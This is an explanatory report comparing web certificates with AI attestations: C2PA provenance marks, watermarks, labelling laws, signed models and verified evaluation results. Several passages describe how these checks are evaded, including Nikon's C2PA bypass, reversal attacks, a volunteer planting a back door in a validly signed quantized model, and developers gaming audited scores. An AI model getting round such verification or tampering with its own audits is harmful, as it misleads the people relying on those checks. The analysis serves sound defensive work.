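- A gatekeeper can penalise the mark's absence.
- The mark costs almost nothing to obtain, in money or labour.
- Absence is informative, because honest parties nearly always have the mark.
- Outsiders can detect a bad issuer, and a gatekeeper can expel it.

| | HTTPS | Trust seals | DNSSEC | Caller ID | Package attestations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
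| Machine check | Yes | No | Yes | Of the signature, not of what the carrier knows | Of the package's origin, not of its safety |
| Penalty for absence | Browser warnings | None | None | Weak, since unsigned calls still get through | Rare and optional |
| Cost | Close to zero since 2015 | Up to $7,999 a year | Free, but laborious and risky | Equipment, fees and checks on customers | Close to zero on supported build services |
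| Informative absence | Yes, for public sites | No | Only for domains known to sign | No | Seldom |
| Expulsion | Yes | No sign of it | Impractical | Detection yes, expulsion rarely | Largely untested |

A mark becomes common mainly because it is easy to get and there is a penalty for going without it. Either condition can partly make up for the lack of the other. Maven's publishers, for example, had to manage their own keys, yet nearly all of them signed. A mark stays useful mainly because someone checks the issuers and expels those who abuse it. Caller ID shows that a mark required by law can still be of little use if nobody reliably removes abusive issuers.

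A missing mark is informative only if the mark is common among honest parties and hard for others to get. A new mark is not yet common, so no scheme can start with this condition met. Chrome dealt with the problem by tightening its warnings as HTTPS spread. An individual party can also make its own missing mark informative sooner by declaring that it always uses the mark. Websites do this with HSTS. DNSSEC does it through the registry's signed fingerprint, which lets a resolver distinguish a domain that has never signed from one whose signatures an attacker has removed.

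Expulsion is only a credible threat if the issuer's customers can switch to another issuer. A site whose CA loses browsers' trust can get a certificate from another CA. In DNSSEC, however, the issuer is the registry, and nobody could stop trusting the .com registry without losing the ability to verify the signatures on every signed .com domain.

*Where else does P-256 live?* (Hurst, 2026) gives three reasons why the web can replace CA keys within months: root programmes can set a deadline, certificates expire soon and mostly renew automatically, and every browser already accepts the alternatives. American caller ID also has central authorities, but 16 of its 19 root keys use the P-256 curve that Chrome is abandoning, and those roots don't expire until 2035 or later. The token on each call depends on the same curve, so carriers' signing and checking systems would all have to support another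 curve first.

The five conditions come from the same few cases they explain, so their good fit is not an independent test. BBB's stricter seal may even have been informative without machine checking, although it covered only a few hundred sites.

### The argument from HTTPS to AI

People who hope that AI attestations will follow the path of web certificates need four premises:

1. HTTPS became common and stayed useful because it met these conditions.
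2. Some attestation about AI can meet them too.
3. Somebody able to penalise its absence has reason to do so.
4. The attestation will still carry the information people want when nearly everything has it.

There is a good case that an attestation can become both common and useful if all four conditions hold for it. If only the last one fails, the attestation may become universal without giving people the information they wanted.

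The first premise may attribute to the mark a success that was due to encryption. HTTPS protects visitors who never think about certificates, and some operators adopted it for speed or browser features. A signature on an image or a model has no effect until somebody checks it. DNSSEC is more like these signatures, because it authenticates records without encrypting anything. Only 7% of domains have it. But there was little demand for encryption itself, so the warnings and the low cost must have contributed to the adoption of HTTPS.

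One objection to the second premise is that machines can check only narrow facts, while people tend to ask broad questions about AI. Software can verify that a particular key signed a file, but it can't verify in the same way that a photograph gives a fair impression of an event or that a company manages its risks well. An issuer could narrow the statement until software can check it, and end up certifying something nobody needed to know. Control of a domain is also a narrow fact, but it's useful because people often know which domain they want to reach. An AI attestation would need a similar link to something the relying party already knows or wants.

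The third premise is that whoever has the power to act will also want to. Browser makers earned nothing when a site stayed on HTTP, and a safer web was good for their business. The companies best placed to enforce AI attestations may have mixed motives, because some of them also develop the models or profit from content that would lack the mark. Phone carriers are a discouraging precedent, since they are paid by volume and many sign whatever their customers send. A legal mandate can partly replace a willing gatekeeper, but the one for caller ID has so far led to signatures on little more than half of calls.

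The fourth premise is vulnerable because a mark becomes more useful to dishonest people as others come to rely on it. Phishing sites got certificates as browsers began to penalise sites without them, and the people who attacked TanStack and Red Hat published malware with accurate records of its origin. The mark was still true in both cases, but it did not help distinguish good from bad because the bad sites and packages also had the property it certified. Browsers could tolerate this because they had separate lists of dangerous sites to deal with fraud. An AI attestation that everyone can obtain would need a similar defence alongside it, or would have to certify a fact worth knowing even about a dishonest party.

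## Provenance marks for AI-generated content

The AI attestation that most resembles a web certificate is a signed record of where an image, video or sound recording came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded, publishes the main standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026) explains that a record can show which camera took a picture, which programs changed it and whether AI was used.

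AI companies sign pictures with Content Credentials to disclose that AI made them, and camera makers let photographers use the same system to show that a camera took theirs. Somebody passing off a fake as a photograph wants to remove the AI mark and obtain the camera mark. Web certificates differ from the AI mark in that all site operators, including fraudsters, want to keep them.

### One image, step by step

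Suppose the chess club's treasurer asks an online image generator for a picture of a knight, to use on a poster. If the generator supports Content Credentials, the following happens:

1. The generator makes the picture and writes assertions about it. These are separate statements, for example that an AI model created the picture, and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture's data and adds this as another assertion. The hash binds the record to the file, because any change to the picture would produce a different hash.
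3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a short document called the claim, which also names the software that wrote it.
4. The company's server signs the claim with a private key and attaches the certificate for the matching public key. A separate service can add a signed date.
5. The generator stores the assertions, claim and signature inside the image file. Together they make up the manifest.
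6. The treasurer adds the tournament's date in an editing program that supports the standard. The program signs a second manifest, which describes the edit and includes the first manifest.
7. A club member opens the poster in a checking tool. The tool checks the signature, checks that the signer's certificate leads back to an issuer on C2PA's trust list, and recomputes the hashes. If everything matches, it displays the picture's history.

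C2PA manages trust much as browser makers do. Since 2025 it has run a programme that approves products and certificate authorities (CAs) and publishes a list of those it accepts. But before a web CA signs a certificate, it checks the key fact, that the applicant controls the domain. In C2PA the CA vouches only for the signer, and nobody except the signer has checked the assertions. A valid record shows that a particular signer made certain statements and that nobody has altered them or the file since. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such a record doesn't prove the content is true.

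### Watermarks that survive copying

Anyone can remove a manifest by taking a screenshot, and some social media sites delete it from every upload. The picture then looks like one that never had a manifest. Some AI companies therefore add an invisible watermark as well.

Software adds a watermark to an image by changing the pixels in a pattern too faint for people to notice. A decoder designed to detect the pattern can usually still find it after someone shrinks, compresses or screenshots the image. Detection is probabilistic, though, so the decoder sometimes misses a watermark or finds one that isn't there. A watermark also holds very little information, often just a reference number.

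A company can also keep a fingerprint of each picture in a database. Unlike the hash in a manifest, the fingerprint stays the same or nearly the same when the picture changes slightly.

| | Signed manifest | Invisible watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Attached to the file | In the pixels or the sound | In the company's database |
| Survives a screenshot | No | Usually | Usually |
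| Information | Full history, including edits | A few details or a reference number | A possible match |
| Main weakness | Easy to remove | Skilled attackers can remove or forge it | Different pictures can match, so a person has to check |

The methods work better together. The watermark can carry an ID number for a manifest that the company keeps on its own server. If somebody strips the manifest from the treasurer's poster, a checking tool can read the number from the watermark and fetch the stored copy.

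Young and colleagues worked out what a tool could conclude if an AI company used all three methods. They listed 60 combinations of results, allowing for attacks and errors, and found that 20 gave high confidence that the file was exactly what the company had signed. In 16 of these, the file still had an intact manifest, and in the other four, the watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint never gave high confidence by itself.

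The hash has to match exactly, which limits how much the watermark helps. When a social network recompresses a picture, the watermark may survive but the hash will no longer match. The tool can then show only that the picture probably came from that company. Young and colleagues would prefer that public tools withhold such weak results or clearly label them as weak.

The 60 combinations are not equally likely, so 20 out of 60 isn't a success rate. The study reasoned about possible attacks and left for later work any research on how viewers respond. It also assumed that the company creates and signs its pictures in a secure data centre. Microsoft has an interest in a standard it helped to found, but the study acknowledges the limits. It expects capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat all three methods, and people who use openly available models to deceive won't add marks.

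The most useful contribution from Young and colleagues may be their account of what they call reversal attacks, which work without breaking any cryptography. An attacker takes a genuine photograph of, say, a police beating and uses an AI tool to erase a speck in one corner. The tool accurately records that AI changed the picture. A platform that labels the picture only "AI" then makes a real event look invented. Young and colleagues suggest displaying the original picture and the region that changed so that viewers can judge whether the edit mattered, though this would help only those who stop to look.

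Text is harder to mark than images. Plain text has nowhere to store a manifest, and paraphrasing can weaken or remove a text watermark.

### What an unsigned image would tell viewers

Supporters of Content Credentials often compare them with HTTPS. Christian Paquin, who co-wrote the Microsoft study, and Alex Bores, a New York legislator, expect that once most media is signed, people will be suspicious of media that isn't. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist, replies that this would mean refusing or demeaning what ordinary people publish.

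Suppose 1,000 images appear to be photographs, and 20 are deceptive while 980 are honest. Here, "signed" means that an image has a credential showing that a camera took it.

| Honest images signed | Deceptive images signed | Honest images left unsigned | Deceptive images left unsigned | Chance that an unsigned image is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 931 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 95% | None | 49 | 20 | 29% |
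| 95% | Half | 49 | 10 | 17% |

If 2% of all images are deceptive and 5% of honest ones carry credentials, a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing credential. At 95%, a missing credential is a reason to look more closely, but most unsigned images are still honest. About 98% of honest images would need credentials before an unsigned image was as likely to be deceptive as honest. HTTPS reached a similar level, but it took more than two decades.

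The last figure in the bottom row understates the problem. Ten of the deceptive images now have a valid credential, and viewers who have learned to rely on credentials will probably trust those ten more than they would have before.

Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own AI detectors are right about 95% of the time when nobody is trying to fool them. If that rate applied equally to real and fake pictures, and all 20 deceptive images were AI-generated, a detector would flag 19 of them along with 49 honest ones, so 28% of flagged images would be deceptive. A detector's flag could therefore be about as strong evidence today as a missing credential would be if 95% of honest images were signed, but only until deceivers learned to evade the detector.

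A deceiver will remove a mark that discloses AI, so an image without one could be either a photograph or a fake whose mark was removed. California's legislators have tried to address this problem. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a plan to label all AI-generated content as fake, label much real content as real, and have platforms display both labels.

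Paquin and Bores are right that a missing credential would mean more if credentials were common. But their comparison with websites is flawed because some images cannot be given credentials. The owner of an HTTP site can usually get a free certificate in half an hour, whereas nobody can now add a record of capture to a photograph from 2015, and someone with a cheap phone may have no way to make one today. Young and colleagues worry especially about people who film human rights abuses without suitable equipment. In such cases, Ottenheimer's objection seems decisive against approaches that treat every unsigned image alike.

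His objection is weaker for organisations that could sign everything they publish. If a government announced that all its videos had credentials, an unsigned video of a minister would be suspicious, much as HSTS makes a missing certificate suspicious for one website. The British government has started in that direction. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial in October 2026, but the trial covers only some of its content, so a missing credential doesn't yet show that a video is fake.

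### Nikon's revoked certificates

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Owners could request a certificate through the company's online service and load it onto the camera. A week later a camera owner, Adam Horshack, announced that he had found a way round the protection (Nikon Rumors, *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*, 2025).

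Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces its notice. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The suspension could not prevent this. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), it stopped new users from installing certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's service.

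Nikon then emailed everyone who had registered to say it would revoke all the certificates it had issued. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email. Revocation worked only where somebody checked for it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other verification sites kept accepting Horshack's fakes. Nikon warns in its manual that a camera that stays offline will still display a revoked certificate as valid, although nobody can view the provenance information on the camera's pictures.

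Nikon's revocation also invalidated the credentials of honest photographers. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of where they came from. A website operator whose certificate is rejected can install a new one and serve the same pages, but a photographer can't retake last week's picture. Signed dates can sometimes limit the damage, because a checking tool can keep accepting pictures from before a key leaked. They didn't help here because the flaw had been present from the first day.

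Nikon's mistake was not an isolated case. Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, showed that even the phone camera app with C2PA's highest current security rating could sign AI-generated images as real photographs. A camera or phone signs images while in the hands of its owner, who may be trying to cheat, whereas an AI company signs on servers it controls, and its staff want the system to work.

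Young and colleagues conclude that trustworthy signing on cameras requires secure enclaves, protected areas of the hardware. They also want checking tools to distinguish strong signers from weak ones. C2PA's approval programme now makes that possible by defining security levels for signing certificates. But viewers would have to understand the levels, and the web's experience with company names in the address bar suggests they may not.

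### Who signs and who displays in late 2026

Google's Pixel 10 phone and some models from Nikon, Leica and Canon support Content Credentials, according to Young and colleagues. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers still images but not video as of December 2026. It also tries to check that the camera was pointing at a three-dimensional subject, because otherwise somebody could photograph a fake on a screen and get a genuine credential. Most of these devices are expensive, and they presumably account for a small share of the pictures people take.

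The large AI companies are further along. Microsoft Designer and Adobe Firefly attach credentials to the images they generate. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a European code that commits them to marking what their systems produce.

The weakest step in provenance marking is how platforms display the marks. In February 2026 Microsoft's researchers made an image with Designer and showed how it appeared on five social networks. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed the credential automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, viewers saw an AI label after the uploader had chosen to add one, which someone trying to deceive them would not do. The examples cover one image on one day, so they show how much the displays vary but not how often each platform misses a credential.

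Search engines and browsers put little pressure on anyone to use provenance marks. Google announced in 2024 that its image search would show credentials in the "About this image" panel, which users have to open themselves. Young and colleagues expect browsers, among other software, to display credentials as the standard spreads.

Nobody appears to publish figures for the coverage of provenance marks comparable to Google's for HTTPS. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no credential, watermark or matching fingerprint until C2PA becomes more common. That is much closer to the first row of the calculation above than to the second.

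### The risk to people who sign

Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a credential could expose a journalist's source. A documentary filmmaker records evidence of a company's wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. Her foreign distributors require C2PA, so she uses editing software that includes it. The software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software writes those details into her files, the footage could identify her, even though she has never used AI.

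WITNESS gave this warning even though it generally supports transparency rules for AI. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, has also objected to C2PA on privacy grounds. Defenders can reply that the standard doesn't require anyone to include a name, and that both Europe and California have tried to limit the use of personal details. California, for example, restricts what an AI company's own checking tool may reveal. But C2PA is an open standard, so someone looking for a source can read the file with a different tool.

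The filmmaker could protect herself by removing the provenance record from her footage. But in the future that Paquin and Bores hope for, the footage would then look suspicious when she needed people to believe it. Visitors to HTTPS websites never faced this choice, because a certificate identifies the website and not the person reading it.

Labels can also be unfair to people who use AI for legitimate reasons. Masnick criticises the watermark Anthropic has added to AI-generated text because a mark that shows only that somebody used AI doesn't distinguish a fraudster from a disabled person or someone writing in a second language.

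### Labelling laws

Governments did little to make private websites adopt HTTPS. They have been much more active on AI-generated content.

| | AI companies | Platforms | Camera and phone makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Must mark output since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | No duty under Article 50 to keep or show marks | No duty under Article 50 |
| California | Must embed hidden marks since 2 August 2026 | Must keep and show marks from 1 January 2027 | Must embed marks by default in new devices from 1 January 2028 |
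| China | Must add hidden labels, and visible ones on many kinds of content, since 1 September 2025 | Must look for labels and inform viewers since 1 September 2025 | No duty under the labelling measures |

The European duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, which also requires those who publish deepfakes to label them. The European Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives the December date for systems already on the market in August. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

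The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how to comply. It concludes that no single technique is good enough. Companies that sign the code must normally put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio and video. For plain text a watermark is enough, and very short texts need none. Signatories must also offer a free checking tool and must not sell tools for removing marks.

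The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July. By 18 November the code had 266 signatories, 103 of whom had signed the section on marking, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission explains elsewhere that companies that don't sign must convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

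The code has a large gap, however, because it only encourages signatories that run platforms to preserve the marks. Under the Commission's final guidelines, a platform that only distributes other people's content doesn't have the labelling duties of someone who publishes a deepfake. An AI company can therefore do everything the law requires, and a social network can still delete the signed record on upload. The watermark may survive, but viewers won't learn of it unless they think to use the right company's checking tool. Companies have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across different systems.

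California's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users to detect standard provenance data, show people that it exists and let them inspect it. These services may not knowingly remove the data if keeping it is technically feasible. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

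California changed its rules for AI companies on 30 September 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the law now covers any generative AI system open to the public in California, not just those with more than a million monthly users. Companies no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden one that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues say that no current method makes a label that hard for a sophisticated attacker to remove.

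They also see a danger in the duty on platforms, because the phrase "widely adopted specifications" in the 2025 bill could include the ordinary, unsigned metadata that cameras have recorded for decades. Anyone can edit the date or camera model in that metadata, so a platform that displayed it beside signed credentials would make a forgery more credible.

China's 2025 labelling measures give platforms the most active role. A platform has to check each file for a hidden label. If it finds one, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none, but the uploader declares the use of AI or the platform detects signs of it, the platform must show viewers a more cautious notice. An earlier regulation forbade people to delete or conceal labels.

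### Applying the HTTPS levers

Free automation did the most to spread certificates among small sites, and it should also work well for AI companies. A company can mark every picture it generates without its users doing anything, just as Squarespace gave its customers HTTPS. Automation helps less with photographs, because people keep their phones and cameras for years and many older devices can't sign securely. Every program that later handles the picture must also preserve its provenance record. Similarly, news sites couldn't move to HTTPS until their advertising suppliers did.

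The decisions of a few large companies could matter even more than they did for web encryption. Most people see pictures through a handful of social networks, search engines and messaging services. If these services kept and displayed credentials, the share of pictures people see that are signed could jump, as Japan's HTTPS share did when several big sites switched. California's deadline in January gives the companies a reason to build the necessary software, and they may find using it everywhere easier than treating Californians differently.

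Warning about all unsigned pictures would be a mistake at present. With 5% of honest images signed, a warning would appear on 951 of the 1,000 images in the example, and people would soon ignore it. A platform could start as narrowly as Chrome did with password pages, for instance by warning only about unsigned pictures attributed to a news agency known to sign all its work. Platforms might not want to, though. Google and Meta sell advertising alongside the pictures and also make AI image generators, so a warning that drove people away from either would cost them money.

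The rewards for adopting provenance marks are weaker than those for adopting HTTPS, which brought faster pages and extra browser features. A photographer gains very little from a credential until somebody disputes the picture. That may be enough for news agencies, but not for someone posting holiday photographs. Artists who generate pictures with AI may even have a reason to choose a tool that doesn't add an "AI" label, if they fear the label will put people off.

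Legal mandates are the strongest tool for getting AI-generated content marked. The American HTTPS order of 2015 covered about a thousand main domains, whereas the labelling laws cover every major AI company that serves Europe, California or China. These laws can do little about someone who runs an open model at home with the marking switched off. The American legal duty to sign caller ID is also a warning, because it produced many signatures that meant little.

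Distrust, which kept web certificates reliable, is the hardest safeguard to transfer. C2PA can remove a signer from its trust list, but removing a major phone maker could discredit the honest pictures of millions of people. C2PA would also have difficulty knowing when to act. Researchers caught Symantec by searching public logs of the certificates it had issued. No public log lists every picture that a camera has signed, and for the filmmaker's sake there probably shouldn't be one. Outsiders may therefore learn that a signer is unreliable only after a fake it signed has fooled people.

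## Signed models and verifiable evaluation results

An AI model is a set of files, so a developer can sign it much as a camera signs a photograph. The largest files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and smaller ones hold settings. Someone who downloads a model may want evidence for any of three claims:

- These are the files that the developer released.
- The developer trained the model in a certain way, on certain data.
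- The model got a certain score on a certain test.

An ordinary signature is enough to verify the claim about files. Training and testing happen on the developer's computers, so outsiders need special hardware or an elaborate mathematical proof to check what happened.

### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free signing tool in April 2025, according to Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. It published the signature format in June, as described by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* sets out the recommended process:

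1. When training ends, the tool computes a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The tool logs in to Sigstore's certificate authority (CA) with an identity, such as a company email address. The CA issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity and stays valid just long enough to sign one model.
3. The tool signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
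4. Sigstore adds the signature and certificate to a public log, and the developer uploads proof of the log entry along with the model.
5. A user's copy of the tool recomputes the hashes, then checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity.

The log lets a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name, much as Certificate Transparency exposes forged certificates. OMS also accepts other kinds of key, including certificates that developers sign themselves, which are useful only to people who already know the developer's key.

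The last step works only if the user knows which identity to expect. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com. An impostor could sign a tampered copy under a similar address, and verification would succeed for a user who checked for the similar address. Few people know which address signs a model, though most know their bank's web domain.

### Who signs models now

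NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue displays a "Signed" badge beside them. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically checks that the downloaded files match their expected checksums, but users have to check the signature themselves, according to the company's *Model Signature Verification*. Checking it takes several typed commands.

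IBM signs Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. Google tried a more automatic approach on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which users uploaded models as usual, and the site signed each one with the uploader's account identity, checked the signature and displayed the result.

Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lets people sign their changes if they create a key and upload the public half. The site's *Signing commits with GPG* shows that an unsigned change has no signing status. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that almost nobody signed changes there in 2023, before OMS existed.

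### The files that people run

Suppose the chess club's treasurer wants to run a chatbot on the club's laptop to answer questions about the rules. The developer's original model is too big, so the treasurer downloads a volunteer's quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely. The developer's signature doesn't cover the copy because its files differ from the originals.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examines the 200 most downloaded collections of compressed copies of models on Hugging Face, 198 of which contained usable files. None of the 198 came with enough published information for an outsider to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. All left out details of the software build, such as the compiler settings, which the file format has no place to store.

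In a trial on four of the collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. Once they added a few missing details (a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part), they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on a standard PC processor. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every machine they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Model publishers could therefore follow the example of the Debian operating system, where outsiders can rebuild more than 96% of packages exactly.

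The volunteer could sign the compressed file instead, but the signature would show only who made it. A volunteer who had planted a back door could also produce a valid signature, just as the attackers published malicious software packages with accurate attestations. The simplest solution is probably for developers to compress and sign their own models, though they are unlikely to produce every size that people want.

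### A chain of training records

Most developers don't publish even an unsigned account of how they trained their models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that developers named a training dataset for 7.1% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, and a base model for 29.6%.

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, propose a system that would produce signed records automatically. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its memory isolated from whoever runs the machine. A TEE can also sign a statement of what software it is running. If a company adapts an existing model for legal work, Atlas does the following:

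1. It hashes everything that goes into the training, including the base model, the legal documents, the code and the settings.
2. The training runs inside the TEE while Atlas records what happens.
3. When training ends, Atlas hashes the new model. A key created in the TEE then signs a record of the inputs, the operations and the result.
4. The record includes hashes of the signed records for the inputs, if they have any. A verifier can follow these links from the finished model back to the base model and its data.
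5. Atlas puts the record in a public log that nobody can alter without detection.

The prototype writes its records in the C2PA format that cameras use for photographs. In preliminary tests, it added less than 8% to training time. But the tests only involved adapting small existing models, one of which sorts search results. Large developers train on thousands of AI chips, and Spoczynski and colleagues leave coordination between many TEEs for future work. They also acknowledge gaps in support for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training.

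Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that whoever runs the log and checks the records is honest. It also excludes physical attacks, although a developer who wanted to cheat might own the machines.

A more basic problem is that the chain of records starts from inputs it can't verify. If a developer fills a file with pirated books and names it "licensed-news", Atlas will correctly record that this exact file went into training. The hash doesn't reveal where the text came from, so somebody still has to open the file and investigate. Model signing has a similar limit. Google (2025) writes that signing a model during training protects its users as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

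Mathematical proofs can replace the trusted hardware but not the investigation. They are also slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys systems that prove each training step. It reports that one system takes two to four minutes to prove a step of light fine-tuning, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation because it proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor. This proof reveals much less about how the developer trained the model than proofs of each step do.

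### A signed test result, step by step

Independent testing of a private model involves two secrets. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a TEE to protect both:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's questions and code.
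2. If the model is too big for the TEE, the developer first has another TEE compress it. That TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed copy.
3. The testing TEE starts up with published software, creates a pair of keys and signs a statement of which software and public key it has. The developer and the auditor each check this statement.
4. The developer encrypts the model so that only the TEE can read it, and the auditor does the same with the test.
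5. The TEE decrypts and hashes both, then runs the test.
6. The TEE signs a statement linking the two hashes to the overall score, and publishes it in a public log.
7. When a customer later uses the model, it runs in a TEE that refuses to load weights with the wrong hash. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the model and its score.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters (weights). They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared its results with those from the same model on an ordinary processor and an uncompressed version on a GPU.

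| | TEE | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.8 | 2.0 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. By these figures, the protected test cost about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, and they estimate that a version on GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

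The design lets a developer test a compressed copy of a model and then sell access to the full model. The signed link in step 2 proves that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU, partly because the two models could process different amounts of text at once.

Repeated testing is another way to get a flattering result. The compressed model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on three set-ups, mostly because language models choose their words partly at random. A developer that could rerun the test in private would publish its best score. The public log should prevent this, but the design doesn't cover attacks that block network traffic. Whoever runs the machine might therefore be able to disconnect it before a bad score reaches the log.

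Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. The parties could repeat the test on several makers' TEEs and let each reader decide which maker to trust. But every extra TEE would hold a copy of the weights and the questions, so a flaw in any one could leak both.

### Proofs without trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without anyone having to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a short fingerprint of the weights, called a commitment. The model answers a question by doing billions of multiplications and additions, which the developer's software rewrites as equations. The software then has to prove to a verifier that all the equations hold.

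Much of the work is checking long sums. In a method called sumcheck, the verifier sends a random number in each round, and the prover uses it to combine the remaining terms into half as many. A sum of about a billion terms therefore takes 30 rounds. A prover who lied about the total would have to guess the random numbers in advance to avoid being caught. For operations that are hard to write as sums, the software proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

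Proving times have fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, or about 0.02 seconds per token. The proof costs 6.4 cents but still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

That may be too expensive for every reply to a customer, but a developer needs to test each version of a model only once. At Solberg's price, a proof for a test of 1,000 questions, at 4,096 tokens each, would cost $64. That price per token is about a quarter of the TEE prototype's, although the hardware and tasks differed.

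| Method | Largest model reported | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE prototype | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 48 times the price of a GPU | Relies on the hardware maker |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41–50 times the running time | Many proofs together can reveal the weights |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 71–93 times the time to process a prompt | Checks one token per proof by default |
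| Lightweight proofs | 7 billion | A few milliseconds | Weaker guarantee |

Solberg describes FlashProve, Anthropic's system, as zero-knowledge, meaning its proofs don't reveal the model's weights. Each Sable proof reveals a little about them, and about 20,000 proofs would give away a private model, so Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. The lightweight method comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). It is fast because the verifier looks at only a small part of the computation, and its security depends on an assumption about how neural networks behave.

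*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that systems like FlashProve prove the wrong computation. AI companies run their models with floating-point numbers, which computers round slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so these systems convert the model to whole numbers. In one of Solberg's comparisons, the converted model and the original gave the highest probability to the same next token 86.3% of the time. A developer could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version too, but this would reduce quality somewhat.

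Song's alternative checks random parts of the original computation and allows for rounding, but its guarantee is much looser. At the default settings, a company could skip almost half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would make the proofs require about 6.6 times the resources.

Proofs also don't keep test questions secret from the developer, who has to run the model on them. An auditor who needs to keep the questions secret is better off with a TEE.

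### What a valid result leaves open

A score can be genuine and still have little to do with safety. Of the three tests in the TEE prototype, one measured general knowledge and another the quality of summaries. Deciding whether a test addresses a risk takes judgement, which neither a TEE nor a proof can supply. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) points out that proving a system meets a specification doesn't prove that the specification is the right one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats checking a test result and deciding whether the test addresses the risk as separate problems.

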